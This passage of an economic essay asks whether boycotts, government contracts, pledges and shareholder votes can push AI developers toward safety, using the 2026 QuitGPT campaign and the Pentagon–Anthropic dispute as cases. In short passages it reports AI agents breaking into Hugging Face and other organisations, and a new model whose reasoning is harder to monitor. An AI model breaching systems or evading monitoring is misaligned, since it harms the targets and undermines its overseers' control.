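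| Average daily uninstalls from February 28 to March 3, compared with the previous 30 days | +200% |
| Downloads on Saturday, compared with Friday | −13% |
| Daily users, compared with a week earlier | −2% |

The 295% means nearly four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday, but it doesn't show how many people that was. If one user in a thousand deletes the app on an ordinary day, about four in a thousand did so on Saturday. At three times the usual rate over four days, the app would have lost an extra 0.8% of its users. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, but it would fit reasonably well with the small fall in daily users.

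Lee compares the 295% with an average daily change of 9% over the previous month. The 9% can't have been steady growth, because uninstalls rising by 9% every day would be 13 times as high after 30 days. Daily counts fluctuate, and a count that doubles one day and halves the next has an average daily change of 25% without growing overall.

Uninstalls are also a poor measure of lost revenue. Deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription, most users never had one, and someone who stops paying may keep the app for its free version.

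Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on Saturday and stayed there for at least four days. The ranking reflects recent downloads, which favours a growing app over one that most interested people already have. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude's free users had increased by more than 60% since the start of the year. If Claude's mobile audience had grown at the same rate and every new user had left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 1% of its mobile audience.

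Claude had also been climbing before the dispute peaked. Quiroz-Gutierrez says it ranked 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, which mocked the arrival of ads in ChatGPT, and had stayed in the top ten since. But it was outside the top 20 on February 22 according to Lee's figures, so the effect of the commercials may have been fading by then.

Payment records are more informative than rankings. Free Press Journal (2026) reports that the firm Indagari analysed card transactions by about 28 million American consumers and found record numbers of new and returning Claude subscribers between January and February. According to Quartz, new subscriptions surged in the weeks between the first reports of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's public statement about it in late February. OpenAI hadn't yet signed its agreement, so anger about the agreement can't explain that surge,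 but the commercials or support for Anthropic might.

Google took no part in the dispute, but US downloads of its Gemini app also rose by 9% over the two days when Claude's jumped, compared with an average daily rise of 2%. ChatGPT's downloads rose by 14% on the Friday. Some people may have been looking for any alternative to OpenAI, but a weekend of headlines about AI probably also led people to try the apps they were reading about.

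A new Claude user may keep using ChatGPT. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 mostly tech-savvy people and found that the active users used an average of 2.8 AI assistants. Of the 14 who had made Claude their main assistant, 11 came from ChatGPT, which is unsurprising because most people start there. If many of the new subscribers kept paying OpenAI, they increased the industry's revenue.

### Two and a half million supporters

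QuitGPT's own numbers grew much faster than the uninstall figures suggest. TechRadar reported more than 17,000 signed pledges from people who had cancelled or promised to. Futurism reported over 700,000 supporters in February, but Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* (2026) notes that nobody had independently verified that figure. In early March, the campaign claimed more than 2.5 million.

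These totals count different things. The campaign's website said its total included anyone who had joined there or shared the campaign on social media. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) explains that the 2.5 million had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott, so the total could include supporters who had never used ChatGPT. The historian Rutger Bregman, who promoted the campaign, expressed reservations about a claim of two million, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Waarom je ChatGPT moet boycotten*.

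Later accounts dropped the qualification. By May, psstpsst was writing in *Raving Against the Machine* that the campaign had mobilised over four million people to cancel their subscriptions.

Even if all 2.5 million supporters had been paying $20 a month and stopped for good, OpenAI would have lost about 5% of its consumer subscribers and $600 million a year, or about 1.5% of the $40 billion a year it was bringing in by December. The true loss must have been much smaller, because only about one in 18 of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users at the time was a paying consumer. If the supporters were typical users and all of them left, about 140,000 would have been subscribers, paying a total of $33 million a year.

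### What the campaign asked of people

In *Opusťte ChatGPT*, Bregman (2026) argues that boycotts succeed when they are narrow and easy. QuitGPT had one target, cancelling took ten seconds, and he thought the alternatives were as good or better. He contrasts it with failed calls to boycott Facebook or Amazon, which were too demanding. One of his examples, the Montgomery bus boycott, fits his argument badly. Black residents of the Alabama city walked or drove to work for 381 days in 1955 and 1956 rather than take segregated buses. Their target was narrow, but the boycott was hard, and they had far more at stake than a ChatGPT customer does.

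Bregman's advice may be good for a campaign, but it makes QuitGPT weak evidence about whether buyers will make sacrifices for others. If Claude is as good as ChatGPT, someone who switches gives up almost nothing, like a shopper who finds a Fair Trade label on a coffee she already likes, at the same price.

The supporters mostly objected to political donations, immigration enforcement, surveillance and military use. Bregman uses AI tools every day and says he isn't against AI, only against funding a company that supports authoritarianism. The campaign's objection to fully autonomous weapons came closest to a concern about loss of control, but a weapon that kills without human approval may be doing exactly what its owner wants. Choosing Claude did not fully avoid military use either, as Welingelichte Kringen reports that it was helping to identify targets in Iran.

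OpenAI did respond, though perhaps not because of lost sales. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company shouldn't have rushed out the agreement, and that he announced amendments to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. Earlier, according to Qubit, pressure from users had encouraged dissent among OpenAI's staff, and Altman told employees that the immigration agency was going too far. Customers, employees and journalists were all complaining, so nobody outside the company can tell whose complaints mattered. But a campaign that cost OpenAI almost no revenue could still have changed its behaviour by adding to those complaints.

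### Why later growth does not settle the question

ChatGPT ended the year with more users than before the campaign. The dated figures that IT之家 collected from OpenAI's announcements show how its growth changed:

| Period | Weekly users at start and end | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| Late March to July 2025 | 500 million to 700 million | 50 million |
| July to October 2025 | 700 million to 800 million | 33 million |
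| October 2025 to February 2026 | 800 million to 900 million | 25 million |
| February to late August 2026 | 900 million to 1 billion | 17 million |
| Late August to September or October 2026 | 1 billion to 1.2 billion | 100 million or more |

Neither the slow growth from February to August nor the jump in September is good evidence of the campaign's effect. Growth had been slowing for a year before the campaign became well known, so a further slowdown was to be expected, and some people may have left in March despite the jump in September.

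The figures are also too coarse to show whether QuitGPT's supporters left. OpenAI rounds them to the nearest hundred million or so, and the 2.5 million supporters QuitGPT claimed are only about 0.2% of 1.2 billion users, so all of them could have left permanently without changing the announced total. Mediasat notes that OpenAI's June figure was monthly, which makes it hard to compare with the weekly ones, and IT之家 lists no weekly figure between February and late August. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), published on June 30, says that people were using the product more often and for more purposes, but increased use by some people could easily hide the departure of a smaller number.

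Anthropic's revenue is just as hard to interpret. It rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express, well above OpenAI's $10 billion a quarter. Subscriptions from boycott supporters could explain little of this growth. If all 2.5 million had bought a $20-a-month Claude subscription and kept it, they would have paid Anthropic $150 million a quarter, or about 2% of the increase between the first quarter and the second.

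Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by use, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Those five paid about $1.7 billion each on average. A decision by one of them could outweigh everything consumers did during the campaign.

To measure the campaign's effect, a researcher would have to know how many customers each company would have had without it. Hainmueller and colleagues could estimate this for coffee because, in every week of their experiment, half of the stores had one label and half had the other. The news about OpenAI, however, reached the whole country in one weekend. Comparing places where the campaign got a lot of attention with places where it got little would help, but those places probably also differed in how many people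 wanted to try Claude anyway.

Users had many other reasons to leave ChatGPT that month. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) describes how OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, an older model with devoted users, in February on about two weeks' notice. OpenAI had first removed the model in August 2025, but restored it after users objected. Those users wanted the model for themselves. Their success shows that a developer can notice its customers' complaints, but not that customers will complain as loudly about harm to strangers.

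### After the agents broke in

Customers who feared loss of control had a more direct reason to act later in the year. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that a large number of its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models the same month. These incidents were much closer to loss of control than a campaign donation or a defence contract, though they fell short of it because the developers could still contain their agents.

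Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, first directed his anger at OpenAI. In *Pause OpenAI, now* (Marcus, 2026), published on September 4, he called the company too untrustworthy to look after the technology it was developing. He was fairly calm about the Hugging Face incident itself. OpenAI had switched off some internal safeguards for the exercise, and he thought good security practice could probably have prevented the attack. He was more worried that the reasoning of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder for people to monitor.

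Five days later, *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) called for a public boycott of all generative AI. Marcus had just read a post by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent systems safe. If that was the view inside Anthropic, which had a reputation for caution, switching a subscription to Anthropic would not have satisfied Marcus.

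Marcus doesn't expect AI to cause human extinction, because he thinks humans are too numerous in their habitats and too resilient. He does fear AI-made pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or worsens, and attacks on vital infrastructure. He thinks the trouble with current AI is that it is unreliable, not too clever. He wanted developers to stop building, or at least deploying, systems that people can't trust, and would lift the boycott once they solved the problem. He preferred legislation and called a boycott a last resort.

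He expected critics to ask about China. That day, the political commentator Alyssa Farah Griffin had written that it was meaningless for the United States to regulate itself while China kept advancing. This is the replacement excuse applied to countries, and here too the replacement might be only partial or come later.

Marcus's answer was a deal with China. That could work for a government, but a customer can't negotiate one. A boycott might help by persuading American politicians that voters care, though the same customers could tell politicians that without giving up AI.

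This boycott was badly designed by Bregman's standards, because it had no single target and offered no substitute. A customer who joined had to give up the whole benefit of generative AI, not just the difference between two similar models. Someone like the translator could lose work to competitors who kept using it.

But in Kaufmann and colleagues' theory, buying less is more reliable than switching, so the action Marcus asked for would probably achieve more per person, though far fewer people would take it.

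### Whether sales changed

ChatGPT's reported growth was fastest in the weeks around Marcus's call. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said it had gained about 100 million weekly users in each of two successive 30-day periods, reaching 1.2 billion. The figures are OpenAI's own. They make a mass departure over the incidents very unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one, because new users would have replaced anyone who left.

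Anthropic's sales also grew, but more slowly. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, or 47%, in the third quarter, after rising by $6.8 billion, or about 145%, in the second. The incidents became public during the third quarter, so they could have put off some customers. But growth would probably have slowed anyway, because hardly any company can more than double its revenue every three months. Financial Express reported that existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier. Most of that increase must have come before anyone knew about the break-ins, so it is weak evidence of how customers reacted to them.

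IT之家 gives no count of paying ChatGPT users between February and December, so its figures can't show whether growth slowed after the incidents. Even monthly figures would need a comparison case, because OpenAI released Astra and its always-on agents, the dots, in September. Customers learned that AI agents could be dangerous at about the same time as they learned that new agents could be more useful, and the net effect on sales doesn't show how strongly they felt about either.

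### Whether there was a safer product to buy

In March, Anthropic had publicly refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI had signed an agreement. Customers could therefore easily tell the two companies apart, even if they disagreed about which was right.

Buyers had no such contrast in the autumn. On October 10, after The New York Times reported another incident at Anthropic, Marcus (2026) concluded in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* that nobody could trust the current generation of agents, whoever made them. He wanted companies to withdraw them from sale like cars with defective brakes. He also quoted David Robinson, who had recently left the industry and thought neither OpenAI nor its peers were being safe enough.

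Counting incidents wouldn't have helped customers much in judging how careful a developer was. A developer that reports a break-in may be more careless than its rivals, or it may monitor its agents better and disclose more of what it finds. One with no reported incidents may be careful or lucky, or may not have disclosed them. Customers who punished every disclosure would also give developers a reason to disclose less.

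Economists call this kind of quality a *credence attribute*, because customers can't check it even after using the product. Nobody can tell from drinking a cup of coffee how much the farmer earned. Hainmueller and colleagues explain that companies that spend money on such qualities can lose out to rivals that make the same claims and spend nothing. Independent certification solves this for coffee by giving shoppers a label they can read on the bin.

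Resistance to loss of control is an extreme case of a credence attribute, a quality that buyers can't judge even after purchase. An inspector can look up what a farmer received, but even a developer's own staff may not know how its next model will behave. Customers could still learn from a trustworthy rating whether a company tests its agents properly and keeps them isolated during dangerous exercises. Without such a rating, a customer's decision to keep a subscription after reading about a break-in is weak evidence of indifference.

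A worried subscriber could still use only the chatbot, without having to guess which developer is safest. In December, OpenAI extended its dots to the $20 plan, less than two months after Marcus called for a recall of agents with internet access. It also switched them on by default for its Enterprise customers. The share of subscribers who leave their dots unused would measure concern better than the number who cancel, although many of those not using them would be protecting their privacy or have nothing for an agent to do.

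## Large buyers and organised buyers

An employer can leave AI agents switched off for 10,000 people, whereas a subscriber who makes the same choice restricts one system. The developer may well ask the employer why. Large customers can also negotiate, and small customers can try to do the same by acting together.

In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). At its full value, that is as much as 417,000 people pay for a $240 annual subscription over the same two years. A million subscribers acting together would control more than twice as much money. The table applies the inputs of the earlier illustrations to each of these buyers, including the imagined training run whose revenue threshold could lie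 anywhere in a $10 billion range:

| Buyer | Payment per year | Share of $40 billion in revenue | Chance of tipping the training run | Change in the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subscriber | $240 | 6 billionths | 1 in 42 million | 5 in a trillion |
| Defense Department contract | $100 million | 0.25% | 1 in 100 | 2 in a million |
| A million subscribers | $240 million | 0.6% | 1 in 42 | 5 in a million |

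Each dollar has the same effect in every row, so this arithmetic gives no size at which a purchase starts to matter. Size does weaken Budolfson's objection, because a surplus that absorbs one lost sale may not absorb 400,000 lost sales. It also makes a customer more visible, since American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose any customer that supplies at least 10% of its revenue, though even the million subscribers together supply less than that.

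Buying in bulk does little to make a selfish buyer consider the harm to others. A company that buys 10,000 subscriptions gets 10,000 times the benefit and adds 10,000 times the risk, but the manager who chooses the model still bears only one person's share of the harm. A government is different if it counts harm to all its citizens. In the earlier illustration, one subscription costs the world about $400,000, of which about $16,000 falls on Americans. Even a US government that cared only about Americans would have good reason to give up $50 of benefit to avoid that harm. In practice, the best-known dispute between a government and an AI developer went the other way.

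### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of blocking prohibited uses.

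In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that surveillance law didn't account for AI, which might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and told him that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, using the replacement excuse as a bargaining position. If Anthropic didn't agree by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is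 a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Anthropic received the formal notice on March 4. That morning, the under secretary who had written the case for the designation emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

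### OpenAI's replacement agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban. It said the agreement included the same two limits, plus one on high-stakes automated decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* calls this perplexing, because the first two appeared to be the demands that had caused Anthropic's agreement to fail.

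The contracts differed in wording and enforcement. According to OpenAI, the department may use its system "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI runs the models in its own cloud, with its own safety software, and says this lets it check whether the department respects the limits. Anthropic had stricter wording but no means of checking. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI offered no proof of its claims, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance misleading at best.

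OpenAI amended the agreement within days. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the new language covers personal data bought from commercial sources, and that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The amendment forbids using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. That wording does not seem to address Amodei's worry about collecting more than the user intended.

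### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that it had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand and had gone beyond what the law on supply chain risks allows. She left the department free to choose another supplier.

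The appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

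Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation. The Pentagon, as the buyer, saw a developer's safety limit as a defect in the product.

That ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

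### More pressure than the contract could buy

At its full value, the Pentagon agreement was worth $25 million a quarter, about half a percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. But Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had asked about the consequences of dealing with Anthropic, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model.

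Lin called the ban on contractors' dealings a "secondary boycott". It had no free riders because the government could punish anyone who didn't take part. No private customer has that power, so the dispute is a poor guide to what a bank or a hospital could achieve with a contract of the same size.

Anthropic kept both restrictions, and its revenue more than doubled in the next quarter. Lin had suspended most of the measures by then, so this growth doesn't prove that Anthropic could have withstood the full ban. Other developers could see that Anthropic had lost a customer over its restrictions and that the customer had found a replacement the same day. Some consumers rewarded Anthropic by subscribing, but a developer deciding whether to copy its restrictions would have to weigh such subscriptions against the chance of a similar ban.

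### Buyers who ask for more safety

The Pentagon also set conditions for Anthropic. It vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before approving it for use, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. These checks cover security and performance and may not detect a tendency to resist human control, but they show that a developer will accept outside testing when an important customer requires it.

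In April 2025, the White House budget office told civilian agencies to test AI before using it in decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, and to stop using systems that fall short unless an official grants a waiver. The policy exempts national security systems, where a failure could be especially dangerous. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Customers who punish disclosure encourage suppliers to stay silent. A reporting duty could help because suppliers would no longer choose whether to disclose.

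Insurers can impose conditions on companies that use AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several, including W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators to approve policies that exclude claims arising from AI. A company without cover for these claims has more reason to buy a reliable model, but only to avoid its own losses, and no insurer could pay claims after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

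If a large customer dropped OpenAI or Anthropic over the July break-ins, it did so with far less publicity than the Pentagon. Some may have demanded stricter terms without outsiders knowing. Large customers also ask for fewer restrictions for ordinary reasons. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A disease agency has good reason to ask about dangerous microbes, so loosening a restriction for one customer doesn't necessarily make anyone less safe.

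### Pledges that bind only if enough people sign

Small customers could gain some of a large buyer's influence through an *assurance contract*, a pledge that takes effect only once enough people have signed, so no signer risks making a sacrifice alone.

The economists Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analysed a version of this in 1989. Members of a group offer money towards a project with a known cost, such as a street lamp, and get it back if the total falls short. When the offers exactly cover the cost, nobody gains by offering less, because the project would then fail. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that the group will fund the project whenever it is worth more to the members than it costs, provided they know how much it is worth to one another. The game also has outcomes in which everyone offers nothing because no single offer would be enough. Bagnoli and Lipman excluded these by assuming that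 players avoid pointless strategies and allow for one another's mistakes.

In 1998, Alexander Tabarrok proposed a way to avoid such failures. In his *dominant assurance contract*, if the pledge fails, the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who signed. Suppose the project needs every member's signature and is worth more to each member than she would have to pay. Signing is then better for her whatever the others do, because she gains from the project if they all sign and gets the bonus if any of them refuses.

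A million AI subscribers could pledge to move to a more careful developer for a year, all starting on the same day. In the earlier illustration, this would lower the probability of catastrophe by about 5 in a million if the new developer's revenue added nothing to the risk. If a catastrophe would cost each person $10 million, the reduction is worth $48 to each signer, counting only her own loss. That is almost as much as the $50 of benefit she gives up by switching. But a selfish signer would gain more by keeping her current subscription while the others switched.

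An impartial signer gets a different advantage. Suppose the translator thinks that the number of other signers is equally likely to be anything from zero to two million. She has a 1 in 2 million chance of completing the million and triggering all their switches. She also has a one in two chance of joining a pledge that would have succeeded anyway, in which case she adds only her own switch. The expected effect of signing is

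1/2,000,000 × 1,000,000 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 switch

She would achieve exactly as much by switching alone. The pledge halves her expected cost, from $50 to $25, because she gives up the better model only if the pledge succeeds. It multiplies her effect only if a developer responds more to a million simultaneous departures than to the same departures spread over several years. That seems plausible, since a developer can see why the signers left.

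### Where a pledge could fail

Tabarrok's guarantee depends on every signature being necessary, but almost none would be with 100 million possible signers and a target of one million. If the bonus were $5, a selfish customer would sign only if she thought the chance of success was below 1 in 11, since she would otherwise expect to lose more than she gained. Such customers would stop signing as the pledge came close to succeeding, and if the pledge stalled just short of the target, a sponsor could owe nearly $5 million.

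The target would be arbitrary, because nobody knows how many customers would have to leave to make a developer more careful. A street lamp, by contrast, has a price. Players in the collective-risk experiments broke most of their pledges when they didn't know the threshold.

Organisers would also have to check that people had switched. QuitGPT's totals included people who had only shared its message. Signers could upload receipts and pay a deposit that they would lose if they switched back, but someone could still use ChatGPT through a work account. Large customers are easier to check. About 250 of them each pay Anthropic at least $10 million a year. Together they spend over $2.5 billion, ten times as much as the million subscribers, and in a group that small each signature could be necessary. But some of them compete with one another, and American antitrust law can forbid competitors from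 agreeing to refuse a supplier.

Signers might disagree about which developer to choose. In March, many would have chosen Anthropic, while some would have thought OpenAI's technical checks protected people better than Anthropic's wording. By autumn, both had disclosed break-ins by their agents. A pledge could name a condition instead of a company, and offer a million subscriptions, worth $240 million a year, to the first developer that lets independent inspectors test its models and publish the results.

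The number of paying users would quickly recover. ChatGPT gained about 140,000 paying users a day for much of 2026, enough to replace a million in about a week. But most of those new users would have joined with or without the pledge, so its effect would remain, apart from any dampening.

### Leaving a company or voting in it

People who dislike what a company does can also try to change it from inside. In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared *exit*, meaning selling a company's shares or boycotting its products, with *voice*, meaning voting as a shareholder. In their model, if most shareholders care even slightly about other people, voting produces the best result for society and exit doesn't. If most are completely selfish, exit works better than voting but generally still doesn't achieve the best result.

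Voting has the advantage over boycotting because the result binds everyone. Suppose a safety measure would cost a developer's shareholders $1 billion and spare the rest of the world $20 billion of expected harm. A shareholder who owns one ten-millionth of the company would lose $100. If she gives other people a thousandth of the weight she gives herself, the measure is still worth about $19 million to her, after counting the other shareholders' losses. Her vote matters only if it decides the outcome, and in that case she gains far more than she loses, so she should vote for the measure. A boycotter with the same values bears the full loss from her own restraint but prevents only a tiny part of the harm, and other buyers may offset some of that reduction.

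The result assumes that voting takes no money or effort, that shareholders spread their money widely enough that none loses much, and that managers obey the majority. It also assumes that voters know which policy does less harm. Founders or trustees who control a developer's board could ignore the majority. Shareholders who agree that AI is dangerous may still disagree about whether slowing down or staying ahead is safer.

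Customers don't have a vote, so their influence depends largely on a believable threat to leave. The Pentagon had one because OpenAI was ready to replace Anthropic. A company whose staff and software depend on one model has a weaker threat, however much it pays. Since Anthropic's share offering, the translator can also buy a share from an existing investor without paying the developer anything. How much her vote would count depends on how many votes the insiders hold.
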